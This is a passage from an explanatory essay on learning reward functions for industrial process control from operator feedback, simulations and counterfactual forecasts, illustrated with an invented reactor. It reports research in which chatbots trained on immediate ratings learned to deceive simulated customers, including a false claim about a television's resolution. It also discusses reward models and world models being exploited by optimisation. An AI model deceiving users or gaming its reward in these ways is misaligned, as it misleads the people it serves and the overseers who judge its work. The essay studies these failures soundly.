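| The same, after correction | 0.028 | 90.1% | 4.2% |

The low figure of 11.6% for annotations added as new records is not a good result, because that method also rejected 78.1% of the policies that were good enough. The last row is the most relevant to a plant because it uses the kind of forecast an operator could plausibly give. It also passed few bad policies.

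However, the simulator supplied all of these annotations. Tang and Wiens call for experiments on how accurately people can forecast the results of actions that were not taken. They suspect that accuracy depends on how far ahead people forecast and how often the action appears in the data.

A plant could run part of that experiment on its own log. Engineers would hide everything after 3:10, tell the operator which action somebody took, and compare the operator's forecast with what followed. This would measure accuracy only for actions that operators take, and forecasts about actions nobody has tried may well be worse. Tang and Wiens point out that annotators can give forecasts without seeing the policy under evaluation. This would make it harder for an operator who dislikes the new software to mark it down.

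### When the forecasts are wrong

Even experts will make systematic errors about unfamiliar actions. *CANDOR* examines where in the doubly robust estimator these errors do the least harm. Annotations can help train the reward model, enter the reweighting term alongside the recorded rewards, or do both.

If annotations enter only the reward model, the estimate stays right on average however biased they are, provided that the log has common support and the analyst knows the operators' action probabilities. If annotations enter the reweighting term, their bias carries into the estimate. The resulting error is

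$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_e}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\bar{W}(a \mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a \mid s)}{\pi_b^{+}(a \mid s)}\right)\epsilon_G(s,a)\right],$$

where ε_G is the average error of the annotations, W̄ is the average share of weight left on the recorded action, and π_b⁺ is the action's total share after the splitting.

Suppose the reactor's operators think high feed would earn 9 an hour, when it really earns 7. Each low-feed hour has an annotation that repeats this mistake, each high-feed hour has a correct annotation for low feed, and the shares are equal. The bracket for high feed is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so the error is 0.5 × 0.99 × 2 = 0.99 and the estimate is 9.49 instead of 8.5. If the same forecasts were used only in the reward model, the 10 recorded high-feed hours would correct the mistake, as they corrected the bad model earlier.

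That correction requires some high-feed hours in the log. If they are removed, the value of high feed can be estimated only from the operators' forecasts. The estimate then becomes 9.5, and nothing in the data contradicts it.

A plant log will often lack common support, because engineers want to evaluate policies that do things the operators don't, and operating procedures forbid some actions outright. *CANDOR*'s guarantee covers the easier case, where the log already contains enough to get the right answer on average and annotations can only make the estimate steadier. It doesn't cover logs that lack common support, where a plant would need annotations most.

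Known action probabilities are also hard to get from a control room. In *CANDOR*'s test on real hospital records, the researchers had to estimate these probabilities by training software to imitate the clinicians. The test used records of patients without kidney disease to evaluate the potassium doses that doctors give to patients who have it. OpenAI's o1 language model supplied the annotations. With 100 annotations, using them only in the reward model gave the smallest error of all the methods, and Tang and Wiens's estimator gave the largest. More annotations improved the best method for a while and then made little difference.

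Random scatter in the forecasts did little harm in *CANDOR*'s simulated tests, but systematic error did a lot. Asking ten operators instead of one won't help if all the operators on a plant overrate the danger of running hot.

### How many forecasts are worth having?

Operators have limited time, and some forecasts make the estimate worse. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) works out which forecasts to request. Its method uses annotations only in the reward model and assumes common support, so a biased forecast makes the estimate less precise without shifting its average.

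Let n be the number of records of an action that are available for training the reward model, σ² the variance of its real rewards, ε the systematic error of the forecasts, and Δ the amount by which the variance of the forecasts exceeds σ². Leaving aside the effects of other actions in the same state, a first annotation does no harm if

$$\epsilon^2 \le \big(1 - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2 - \Delta\right).$$

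Rough forecasts are worth having mainly for rare actions. Suppose the reactor's rewards and the operator's forecasts both have a variance of 4, so that Δ = 0. For high feed, with 10 records, the right-hand side is about 4.4, so a first forecast helps even if the operator is typically wrong by 2. For low feed, with 990 records, it is about 0.04, so the operator would have to be within 0.2.

A second or third annotation may have the opposite effect to the first. Xiang and colleagues find four patterns, depending on whether the variance of the forecasts is more than twice that of the real rewards and whether the systematic error is large.

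| Scatter in forecasts | Systematic error | Effect of collecting more | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below twice the real variance | Small | Every forecast reduces the error | As many as possible |
| Below twice the real variance | Large | The error falls, then rises | A limited number |
| Above twice the real variance | Small | The error rises, then falls | A large batch, or none |
| Above twice the real variance | Large | Every forecast increases the error | None |

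For high feed on the reactor, a "small" average error is one below about 0.44. If an operator's forecasts are off by 1 on average, they exceed that limit, and the best number to collect is only two. The number is this low because the 10 real records soon become more trustworthy than many forecasts that are all wrong in the same direction.

In the third row, a large batch of forecasts is better than none only if the systematic error is small enough. Obtaining forecasts one at a time and stopping when they don't help would miss the benefit of a large batch.

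Xiang and colleagues tested their method for dividing a budget among several sources of annotations. It cut the mean squared error by 20.58% on an artificial clinical problem, compared with using no annotations. It cut the error by 10.77% on a problem built from 6.1 million records of students working through online exercises, with forecasts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

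Much simpler rules did nearly as well. One of them, repeatedly buying the forecast with the largest immediate benefit per unit of cost, gave a reduction of about 10.6% on the education problem, so a plant probably doesn't need the sophisticated algorithm.

The method requires the bias of each source as an input. When the researchers estimated this from a pilot, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%, which is still most of the benefit. But the pilot used 20 real rewards for every combination of state and action, and collecting those for an action that operators have never taken would require a new trial on the plant.

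### Language models as forecasters

Language models can produce forecasts in bulk. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used five models to forecast how a different dose of potassium or sodium would have affected a hospital patient's blood. The models were OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each received a summary of the patient's condition and a paragraph from a medical reference work on what affects the result.

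In *APRIL*, the models forecast only the laboratory value. A formula written by the researchers then turned that value into a reward, which was 1 inside the normal range and decreased smoothly outside it. This kept the forecast separate from the judgement, which came from the formula without anyone having to be asked. A plant could do the same with forecasts of output and temperature. If engineers later revised their estimate of the penalty p, they could rescore all the old forecasts without needing new ones.

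The benefit depended on how much the new policy differed from the old. When the researchers used records of women to evaluate the treatment of men, the doses were much the same and there was little to improve. When they used patients on low doses to evaluate a policy of high doses, the best annotations cut the typical error by 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. About 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium were enough for most of the improvement. Combining two models did no better than using the best one.

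These results are encouraging for a plant, where the new policy does unfamiliar things. However, the researchers could check individual forecasts only for the doses that patients had actually received. Potassium replacement is also a routine treatment with well-known effects, and a language model's training data will contain far more about it than about the quirks of one distillation column.

Cases with surprising effects are a harder test. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), Yanjie He tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 real cases from economics and social science. In one case, a daycare centre began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents then came late.

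When the models had to say whether something went up, went down or stayed the same, they were about as accurate on counter-intuitive cases (69%) as on obvious ones (68.2%). Asking them to reason step by step helped less on the counter-intuitive cases, where it raised accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 26.7 on the obvious ones. Scores on the counter-intuitive questions also varied greatly between models, from 43.2% for GPT-4.1 to 94.5% for GPT-5.2, so the weakness on these questions may be fading as models improve.

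Two of the study's results matter for anyone using these models as annotators. Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive questions only from 69% to 71.9%, so the errors were mostly systematic, the kind that *CANDOR* found most harmful. When the prompt cited a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on all the three-way questions fell from 72% with a plain question to 34.2%. An engineer who wants an independent forecast should therefore keep the operators' opinion out of the prompt.

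Plants can respond in counter-intuitive ways. For example, adding cold water to a boiler drum can briefly lower the water level because it collapses steam bubbles. A model will probably account for that textbook case, but it may not account for a similar effect that only one plant's operators have noticed.

### From forecasts to preferences

Some researchers do ask the judgement question about logged moments. In *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action Preference Query*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) take a state from the log and ask whether the learned policy's action would be better than the recorded one. If so, the software lets the policy move away from the log at that point; otherwise, it pulls the policy back towards the recorded action. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the answers raised the average score from 48.3 to 62.2, while limited practice on the simulator raised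 it only to 52.0.

The method improves a policy but doesn't learn a reward. It needs a log that already has a reward at every step, and it uses the answers only to adjust how closely the policy follows the log. The answers came from a program trained to do the task well, which could answer 100,000 questions. An operator who answered one a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 200 working days to answer that many.

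A follow-up, *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026), found that questions about actions far from the log can harm the policy. If the answer favours an unfamiliar action, some algorithms raise their estimate of its value with no data to correct it, and the policy moves further from the log. Zhou and colleagues, whose answers also came from a trained program, therefore ask only about actions reasonably close to the recorded ones. On the reactor, this restriction could rule out the questions about high feed that reveal the most about the penalty.

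Learning preferences from what-if questions also requires a choice between outcomes. The forecast should be in physical terms, such as tonnes and degrees, because the reward is still unknown. The operator then chooses between the forecast outcome and the recorded one, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns that choice into evidence about the reward, as it does for two logged segments.

Suppose an operator consistently preferred the recorded 10 tonnes at 170 °C to a forecast 12 tonnes at 185 °C for an ordinary hour on the reactor. This would only confirm what we already suspected from the log, that p is above 2. With the new catalyst, the forecast would be 14 tonnes at 185 °C, a choice not found in any pair of logged hours. If the operator still preferred the recorded hour, that would show that p is above 4.

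An operator who is asked only "would that have been better?" relies on a forecast that stays unstated and can distort the answer. Suppose the operator doubts the catalyst and expects 13 tonnes. A "no" then means only that p is above 3. An analyst who assumes everyone expects 14 tonnes will conclude that p is above 4, and may keep the plant at low feed when the operators would prefer the extra output.

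Evidence from chatbots suggests that mixing the two questions can do serious harm. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on purchases, restaurants and courses. When the evaluator rated the advice straight after the conversation, training raised the ratings but lowered the real benefit to customers. One chatbot learned to say that televisions had a resolution they didn't have. When the evaluator first saw a simulation of what the customer bought and whether it met their needs, training raised both the ratings and the benefit.

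A language model played the evaluator during training, though a study with human users also favoured the second method. The comparison with plants is also limited, because the chatbots learned to make people too optimistic, and nobody is trying to persuade an operator who reviews an old log. The risk would be more similar if the software that proposed an action also described what the action would achieve.

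Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even when they are somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the errors. Something similar should hold for learning an operator's preferences. If the operator prefers 10 tonnes at 170 °C to 12 tonnes at 185 °C, we learn about the penalty from that answer even if raising the feed would really have taken the reactor to 190 °C. The wrong forecast would still mislead anyone who used it to evaluate a policy. So engineers can use cruder forecasts to learn what operators want than to decide whether to let new software run the plant, as long as the operator judges the outcome on the screen and not the one they expect.

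## What is gained by showing operators simulated behaviour?

A simulation can show operators states that the plant has never been in, including ones that nobody would want it to enter. The invented reactor has never run hotter than 185 °C. Its log fits a flat penalty of 5 above 180 °C and a penalty of 1 for each degree above 180 °C equally well, because both come to 5 at 185 °C. At 210 °C, the two penalties would be 5 and 30. If an operator sees simulated hours at 185 °C and 210 °C with the same output, and strongly prefers the cooler one, the flat penalty is wrong.

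What-if questions can also cover unfamiliar actions, but someone has to forecast the result. With a simulation, software predicts the plant's behaviour over the next few hours, and the operator only has to judge it.

### Learned models and physics-based simulators

Engineers can train a dynamics model from the log alone, then simulate a whole trajectory by feeding each prediction back into the model. However, the model is least reliable in states where the log has little data, which are often the states engineers most want to ask about.

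A physics-based simulator instead uses equations for the flow of material, heat and energy and for reaction speeds. It can make sensible predictions outside the recorded range if the equations still hold there. Some plants already have one for training operators, who use it to practise start-ups and emergencies on copies of the control-room screens. But Durkin and colleagues point out that most plants don't have an accurate simulator.

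A model learned from the old log contains no information about the new catalyst, but in a physics-based simulator, engineers could change the reaction rate and show operators the result.

### ReQueST's four kinds of question

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which designs simulated behaviour specifically to learn from people's reactions to it. It first learns which starting states are likely and how the environment responds to actions. It then generates trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict these labels, and the reward for a step is

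$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c,$$

where p(c | s,a,s′) is the predicted probability of label c and R_c is a fixed score for that label. In one experiment the scores were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so a step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe scored 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

The researchers chose these scores themselves. In this form, ReQueST learns which states are unsafe but not how much output people would give up to avoid them, so it wouldn't estimate the reactor's penalty. Reddy and colleagues note that users could compare trajectories instead of labelling steps, and that would suit the reactor better.

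In each round, ReQueST generates one trajectory of each of four kinds.

| Simulated behaviour | Reason for showing it | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | The answer is likely to change the reward model | A run near 180 °C, if the networks disagree about where "too hot" begins |
| Highest predicted reward | The model may be wrong to rate this behaviour so highly | A run at ever higher feed, if the model has learned only that output is good |
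| Lowest predicted reward | The training data need examples of danger | A runaway to 210 °C |
| Most novel | The networks may all be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour | A long spell at very low feed |

ReQueST measures uncertainty by how far each network's prediction lies from the ensemble's average. This is mathematically the same as the information gain that Shin and colleagues tried when choosing pairs of logged segments. However, they could only choose from the log, while ReQueST can construct the behaviour it needs.

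The highest-reward question is particularly useful because it reveals a bad reward model before anyone acts on it. In a navigation task, the early training data contained neutral points near the start and good points further up and to the right. The reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards past the goal in the same direction. ReQueST's first highest-reward questions therefore showed the far corner, and the simulated user's neutral labels corrected the mistake. A user can also use the questions to decide when to stop labelling, for example once the behaviour the model rates highest looks good and the uncertain cases look hard to judge.

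The navigation task was also the main test of safety. During training, the software-controlled agent started in the lower left of a square, far from a trap in the upper right. In the final test it started next to the trap and had to get round it. Two competing methods collected feedback only on places the agent reached during training, which rarely included the trap. They recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST classified all the unsafe states correctly without the agent visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap.

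This result is less relevant to plants than it sounds. The users were simulated and always gave the right label. The software already contained the rules of movement, so it had no dynamics to learn. Each question was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, whether or not the agent could get there, so ReQueST's questions could cover the whole map. When the final test started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the competing methods, and sometimes did worse. The benefit came from questions about places missing from the training data.

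In a car-racing game, ReQueST had to learn the dynamics, and it did so from data collected by driving at random. No plant would allow random control. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead. A plant log contains safe demonstrations and perhaps a few failures.

### Realistic or informative?

The most informative question may show something that could never happen. ReQueST handles this trade-off by choosing the trajectory τ that maximises

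$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where J(τ) is the score for one of the four kinds of question, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the learned model, and λ sets how much realism counts.

Suppose ReQueST is searching for an uncertain case on the reactor and has two candidate runs. One is at 185 °C, with a disagreement score of 0.3 and a probability of 10%. The other is at 210 °C, with a score of 0.6 and a probability of 0.01%. ReQueST picks the hotter run only if λ, the weight on log-probability, is below about 0.043. With a larger λ, it would keep choosing temperatures that the operators already know well.

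The best setting varied between tasks. For recognising handwritten digits, a moderate amount of realism worked best. In the navigation task, ignoring realism was essential, but the researchers had designed the task that way. In car racing, the best results came from showing only trajectories that were possible under the learned model. Without that restriction, the optimiser produced videos that people would have struggled to interpret, even with a high λ. The researchers solved this by starting each simulated drive from a real recorded moment and generating the rest with the learned model. Engineers could do the same with moments from a plant log, which would at least give operators a familiar starting point.

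The car-racing task also showed the value of asking about dangerous behaviour. Of the four kinds of question, removing the lowest-reward one did the most harm, because the car rarely left the road unless the software searched for ways to make it do so. Plant logs probably contain few dangerous situations too, since operators work hard to avoid them.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that gives up realism almost entirely and doesn't use a dynamics model. Language models generate a short list of measurable features and an estimated plausible range for each. The software then makes up trajectories by choosing a random total for each feature within its range. A person compares pairs of trajectories by their totals, and the software fits a weight to each feature.

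On the reactor, EARS might have an operator compare a day with 260 tonnes and four hours above 180 °C to a day with 240 tonnes and none. The first day is worth 260 − 4p, so the operator's penalty p is below 5 if they prefer the first day and above 5 if they prefer the second. The old reactor can't produce the first day, because four hours at high feed add only 8 tonnes, but the comparison is still more informative about the penalty than most comparisons of real days would be.

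EARS was tested on simulators of pandemic policy, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. A language model answered the questions, using a written description of the goal. For one insulin goal, the learned reward scored 0.85 on how well it ranked 500 trajectories, where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct order and 0 is no agreement. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. On one of the two traffic goals, however, EARS did worse than the directly written reward.

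In another test, which used answers computed from the true reward, EARS did about as well as or better than methods that learned from real trajectories. However, the researchers did the scoring on the same 500 trajectories they had used to fit the formula for these answers.

No people took part, and the learned rewards needed 1,000 or more answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that may be physically impossible. Experienced operators might find this hardest. Someone who has run a reactor for twenty years may refuse to believe in a day with 260 tonnes and only four hot hours, or may assume that something else went wrong that day.

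### A test with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried ReQueST with people instead of simulated users. The task was to collect apples in a three-dimensional video game. In one version the agent could fall off the edge of the arena, and in the other it had to avoid touching two blocks.

Twenty paid contractors spent 160 hours exploring the worlds, with instructions to stay safe but go everywhere. The researchers used the recordings to train a model that generated video of what would follow a sequence of actions. A contractor then watched simulated clips and drew a curve for each, showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The other 200 showed behaviour that the current reward model rated as very good or very bad. Drawing the curves took 10 hours.

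In the cliff-edge world, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times during training, even in the best case. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of which were mistakes that contractors made while exploring.

Removing every recording that contained an unsafe event made little difference to how safely the final agent behaved, so a plant log without disasters might still be enough to teach software to avoid them. But the contractors had deliberately explored the whole arena, even near the edge. Plant operators usually avoid such exploration, so a log of 160 or even 16,000 hours may cover much less of what the plant can do.

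The simulated video caused problems for both the people and the agent. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw a neutral score when a clip was too blurry to follow, so some simulator failures were recorded in the reward data as neutral behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues think poor video was also the main reason for the reward model's mistakes.

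They had hoped to check the finished agent in the simulation before letting it act in the game, but the simulation wasn't good enough. Instead, they chose the reward model's training settings by trying the resulting agents in the game. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in the real world, and on a plant it would amount to the trials that these methods are meant to avoid.

The contractors could see when the video was bad, but a control-room display shows numbers and trend lines, so a wrong temperature looks as clear as a right one.

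### Simulating only policies that might be best

ReQueST's questions can cover behaviour that no sensible policy would ever produce. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method, Sim-OPRL, that spends its questions on policies that could still turn out to be the best:

1. Fit several dynamics models to the log. Where they disagree about what happens next, treat the prediction as uncertain.
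2. Keep several reward models that fit the answers so far. For each one, find the policy that does best in the simulation, subtracting a penalty wherever the dynamics models disagree.
3. Simulate these candidate policies, and find the two trajectories whose comparison the reward models disagree about most.
4. Ask a person which of the two is better.
5. Refit the reward models with the new answer and return to step 2, until the person has answered as many questions as planned.
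6. Train a final policy on the average reward model, subtracting penalties for uncertainty about both the reward and the dynamics.

Step 2 can be written as

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(\hat{R}_i(s_t,a_t) - \lambda_T\, u_T(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where R̂_i is the i-th reward model, u_T measures disagreement between the dynamics models, and λ_T sets the size of the penalty. The method is optimistic about rewards, since any policy that is best under one plausible reward gets a chance. It is pessimistic about dynamics, since there is little point in asking about behaviour that the simulation can't predict.

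Of the seven reward models that disagreed about the reactor's penalty, three make high feed the best policy and four make low feed the best. If the dynamics models agree well, Sim-OPRL simulates some hours of each policy, and the operator says which went better. Once the answers have pushed all seven penalties above 2, every candidate policy runs at low feed and there is nothing left to decide. This saves the operator's time, but it doesn't settle whether the penalty is above 4, so the catalyst question is still unanswered. To answer it, engineers would have to put the new catalyst into the simulation before asking the operator.

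Pessimism can also keep the operators from being asked a useful question. High feed is worth at most 2 an hour more than low feed, even if the operators don't mind the heat at all. If the dynamics models' predictions for high feed differ so much that pessimism lowers its estimated value by more than 2 an hour, no candidate policy will use it and the operators will never see it. This could easily happen, because the log has only 10 hours of high feed.

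Pace and colleagues compared Sim-OPRL with Shin and colleagues' approach, which asks uncertainty-based questions about logged trajectories. They also tested a method that could try policies in the real environment. The table shows how many answers each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Questions about logged data | Sim-OPRL | Live interaction |
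|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In the sepsis task, the software repeatedly decides whether to give a simulated patient antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs or mechanical ventilation. If an operator took two minutes over each comparison, 225 answers would take 7.5 hours and 642 would take more than 21. With a better dynamics model, the number of answers might fall towards the 75 needed with live interaction, where the method could correct its model as it went along.

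The five-state problem shows most clearly why simulation helps. Every trajectory in its log passed through the same undesirable state, so comparing two of them revealed little about how bad that state was. Sim-OPRL could simulate a trajectory that avoided the state and include it in a comparison. Similarly, if every recorded start-up on a plant sent gas to the flare, no comparison of two of them would show how much operators disliked flaring.

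All the answers came from the true reward function, so these experiments don't show how well people would answer. The sepsis log was also unusually helpful. It contained 10,000 simulated episodes from a nearly optimal policy that sometimes acted at random, which gave the models some examples of other treatments.

The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing some of them on the five-state problem. Removing pessimism about the dynamics from the final policy reduced performance. Removing it only from the simulated questions also reduced performance, because the method then wasted questions on behaviour it couldn't predict. With a small log, it needed many more answers to reach the same standard. These tests used a tiny artificial problem, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

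The quality of the logged behaviour also mattered, but better behaviour did not always make learning easier. The running robot needed 50 answers with data from random actions and 30 with data from mostly skilled behaviour. But on the five-state problem, a log of perfect behaviour was hard to learn from because every trajectory was the same. A plant whose operators all follow the same procedure equally well could have this problem.

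### A correct answer about the wrong behaviour

The main weakness of showing operators simulated behaviour is that the plant may not behave as simulated, so an operator can judge a simulation perfectly and still mislead the software.

Suppose the reactor's 10 hours at high feed were all single hours between long stretches of low feed, so it never had time to heat up fully. If it stayed at high feed for a whole shift, it would reach 195 °C. A model trained on 990 hours at 170 °C and 10 at 185 °C might smooth over the difference and predict 182 °C at high feed. Suppose also that an even better catalyst raises high-feed output to 16 tonnes an hour, and that the emergency system shuts the reactor down at 190 °C.

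The software shows the operator a simulated shift with 16 tonnes an hour at 182 °C. With the penalty of 5 subtracted, this is worth 11 an hour, compared with 10 at low feed, so the operator rightly prefers it. From this preference, the software correctly infers that the penalty is below 6. But it then trains a policy in the same simulation, and on the real plant that policy keeps the feed high until the reactor shuts down.

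More answers wouldn't help, since every operator would see 182 °C. ReQueST's highest-reward question wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would come from the same faulty model. Sim-OPRL's penalty might help if its dynamics models predicted different temperatures for a long spell at high feed. But they would all have been trained on the same 10 isolated hours, and could easily predict the same wrong temperature.

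The error can also spread to the reward model if the reward depends on the feed setting, because the software then learns that high feed is good, which is false on the real plant. A reward that depends only on output and temperature avoids this. It is therefore safer to build the reward from the results shown on the screen than from the actions that produced them, and the reward will still be usable when somebody fixes the simulator.

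As with what-if questions, operators may judge the outcome they expect instead of the one on the screen. If an operator rejects a run because "it would never stay at 182", that is a sensible comment about the plant, but the software will record a strong dislike of 182 °C and may raise the penalty above its true value.

### Asking whether the simulation is realistic

A possible remedy is to ask operators how realistic the simulation is. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) show people two simulated trajectories, ask which is more realistic rather than which is better, and use the answers to correct the dynamics model. Sim-OPRL fits its dynamics model to the log and then leaves it unchanged.

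Their example is a maze in which a faulty model lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A person asked which route is better may choose the shorter one, and the software will then learn to send the agent through walls. The same person will reject that route if asked which one is more realistic.

The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a different score. The reward of a trajectory σ is replaced by its log-probability under the dynamics model T̂,

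$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

so the model expects people to pick the trajectory that it considers more likely. Suppose the reactor model predicts 182 °C, with a typical error of 3 °C and a bell-shaped spread. Shown one run that reaches 182 °C and one that reaches 195 °C, it gives a chance of about 1 in 12,000 that an operator will find the hotter run more realistic. If the operator does, the answer is a great surprise to the model and training moves its prediction upwards.

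In mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, models trained on 500 recorded moves predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. Accuracy rose to 97.2% after 1,600 answers about the moves where the models were most uncertain, but only to 93.2% after the same number of answers about randomly chosen moves. In another puzzle, random questions made the model worse than it had been before training.

Comparisons are an inefficient way to teach dynamics, though. Starting from scratch, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million answers to match what 1,000 recorded moves could teach, and all of those answers came from a program that checked against the true rules. The researchers also aim to correct obvious errors, such as objects passing through walls, rather than subtle ones in areas like thermodynamics. The difference between 182 °C and 195 °C is subtle to most people, but perhaps not to an operator who watches that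 reactor every night. Asking the operator what temperature they expect would make more sense, since one number contains far more information than a choice between two runs.

Operators could also explain their preferences. Like ReQueST, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses a simulator learned from recordings that contain no rewards, but it collects people's reasons as well as their choices. On a plant, a reason could show whether an operator dislikes the outcome or doubts the simulation. If an operator rejects the simulated shift "because it would run away by midnight", engineers should check the model's temperatures before they count the answer as a preference.

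## What goes wrong when the learned policy leaves the logged region?

A reward model can have a small average error on the plant log and still lead to a policy that runs the plant badly. Suppose a reward model fitted to the invented reactor's log leaves out the penalty for running hot. It correctly scores an hour at low feed at 10, but it scores an hour at high feed at 12 instead of 7. High feed makes up only 10 of the 1,000 logged hours, so the average error over the log is 10 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.05 an hour.

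A policy optimised for this reward model runs at high feed all the time. The model predicts that the policy will earn 12 an hour, but it earns 7, less than the 9.97 the logged operators earned.

Testing the model on comparisons of logged hours would hardly reveal the fault, because in about 98% of randomly chosen pairs both hours come from the same mode. For those pairs, the faulty model makes the same prediction as a correct one.

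The damage depends on how differently the policy behaves from the operators. Let d(s,a) be the share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s, μ(s,a) the same share in the log, and e(s,a) the reward model's error. The error in the policy's predicted hourly reward is then at most

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,|e(s,a)| \;=\; \sum_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\;\mu(s,a)\,|e(s,a)| \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon,$$

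where ε is the average size of the error over the log and C is the largest ratio of d to μ, which is Jiang and Xie's measure of coverage. For a policy that always runs at high feed, C is 100, and 100 × 0.05 gives the full error of 5. For one that always runs at low feed, C is about 1.01, so the error can't be much more than 0.05. If the policy takes an action that isn't in the log at all, C is infinite and the log sets no limit on the error.

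### How errors in the reward and the dynamics combine

The missing penalty is an error about what operators want. The dynamics model can also be wrong about how the plant will behave, as when it predicted 182 °C instead of 195 °C for a long spell at high feed. Optimisation makes both kinds of error more harmful because it picks the policy with the highest predicted score, which may be high because the policy is good or because errors in the models inflate it.

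The highest estimate tends to overstate the chosen recipe's value, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose 20 operating recipes are each worth 10 an hour, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 11.9, but the chosen recipe will still earn 10. With 1,000 recipes, the highest estimate will average about 13.2, so the overstatement grows as more recipes are compared.

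A thorough search can also make the true result worse. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that optimising an imperfect reward beyond some critical point often lowers performance on the true objective. This would happen in the reactor if operators could set the feed anywhere between its two modes, with temperature rising in step with output. Raising the feed would first increase the true reward from 10 to about 11.3, at 180 °C. Just above that temperature, the penalty would cut it to about 6.3. A reward model without the penalty would predict rising reward up to 185 °C, so it would not indicate where to stop.

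Errors in the dynamics model can grow with time as well, because a simulation uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most δ, and the plant multiplies any existing error by at most L at each step. After H steps, the total error is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}),$$

which grows roughly like δL^H/(L − 1) when L is above 1, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. With δ = 0.1 °C and L = 1.1, the error after 24 hourly steps could reach almost 9 °C. With L = 0.9, it would stay below 1 °C. Many reactors run reactions that release heat, and a hotter mixture reacts faster and releases more. If the cooling can't keep up, a small temperature error will grow.

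A wrong dynamics model matters most when it reverses the order of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model T̂ of the true dynamics T *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi).$$

If the available policies include every small variation on even one policy, a dynamics model or reward function must rank some pair in the wrong order unless it ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same value. Limiting the choice to a short list of policies helps more with reward errors than with dynamics errors. Under mild conditions, some imperfect reward function will rank the whole list without reversing any pair, but there is no such guarantee for dynamics models.

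These proofs show only that a reversed pair exists. An optimiser may not find it, and the loss may be small, but it can also be severe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath it, a situation its software did not account for.

### Good predictions and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward models that predict people's choices well but produce bad behaviour. They call this *reward misidentification*. None of their tasks involved a process plant. For each task, they generated 324 runs of a simulated robot and used the known true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

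| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The bad policies scored higher than the good ones under the learned rewards, so the policy training was not at fault. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124 under it.

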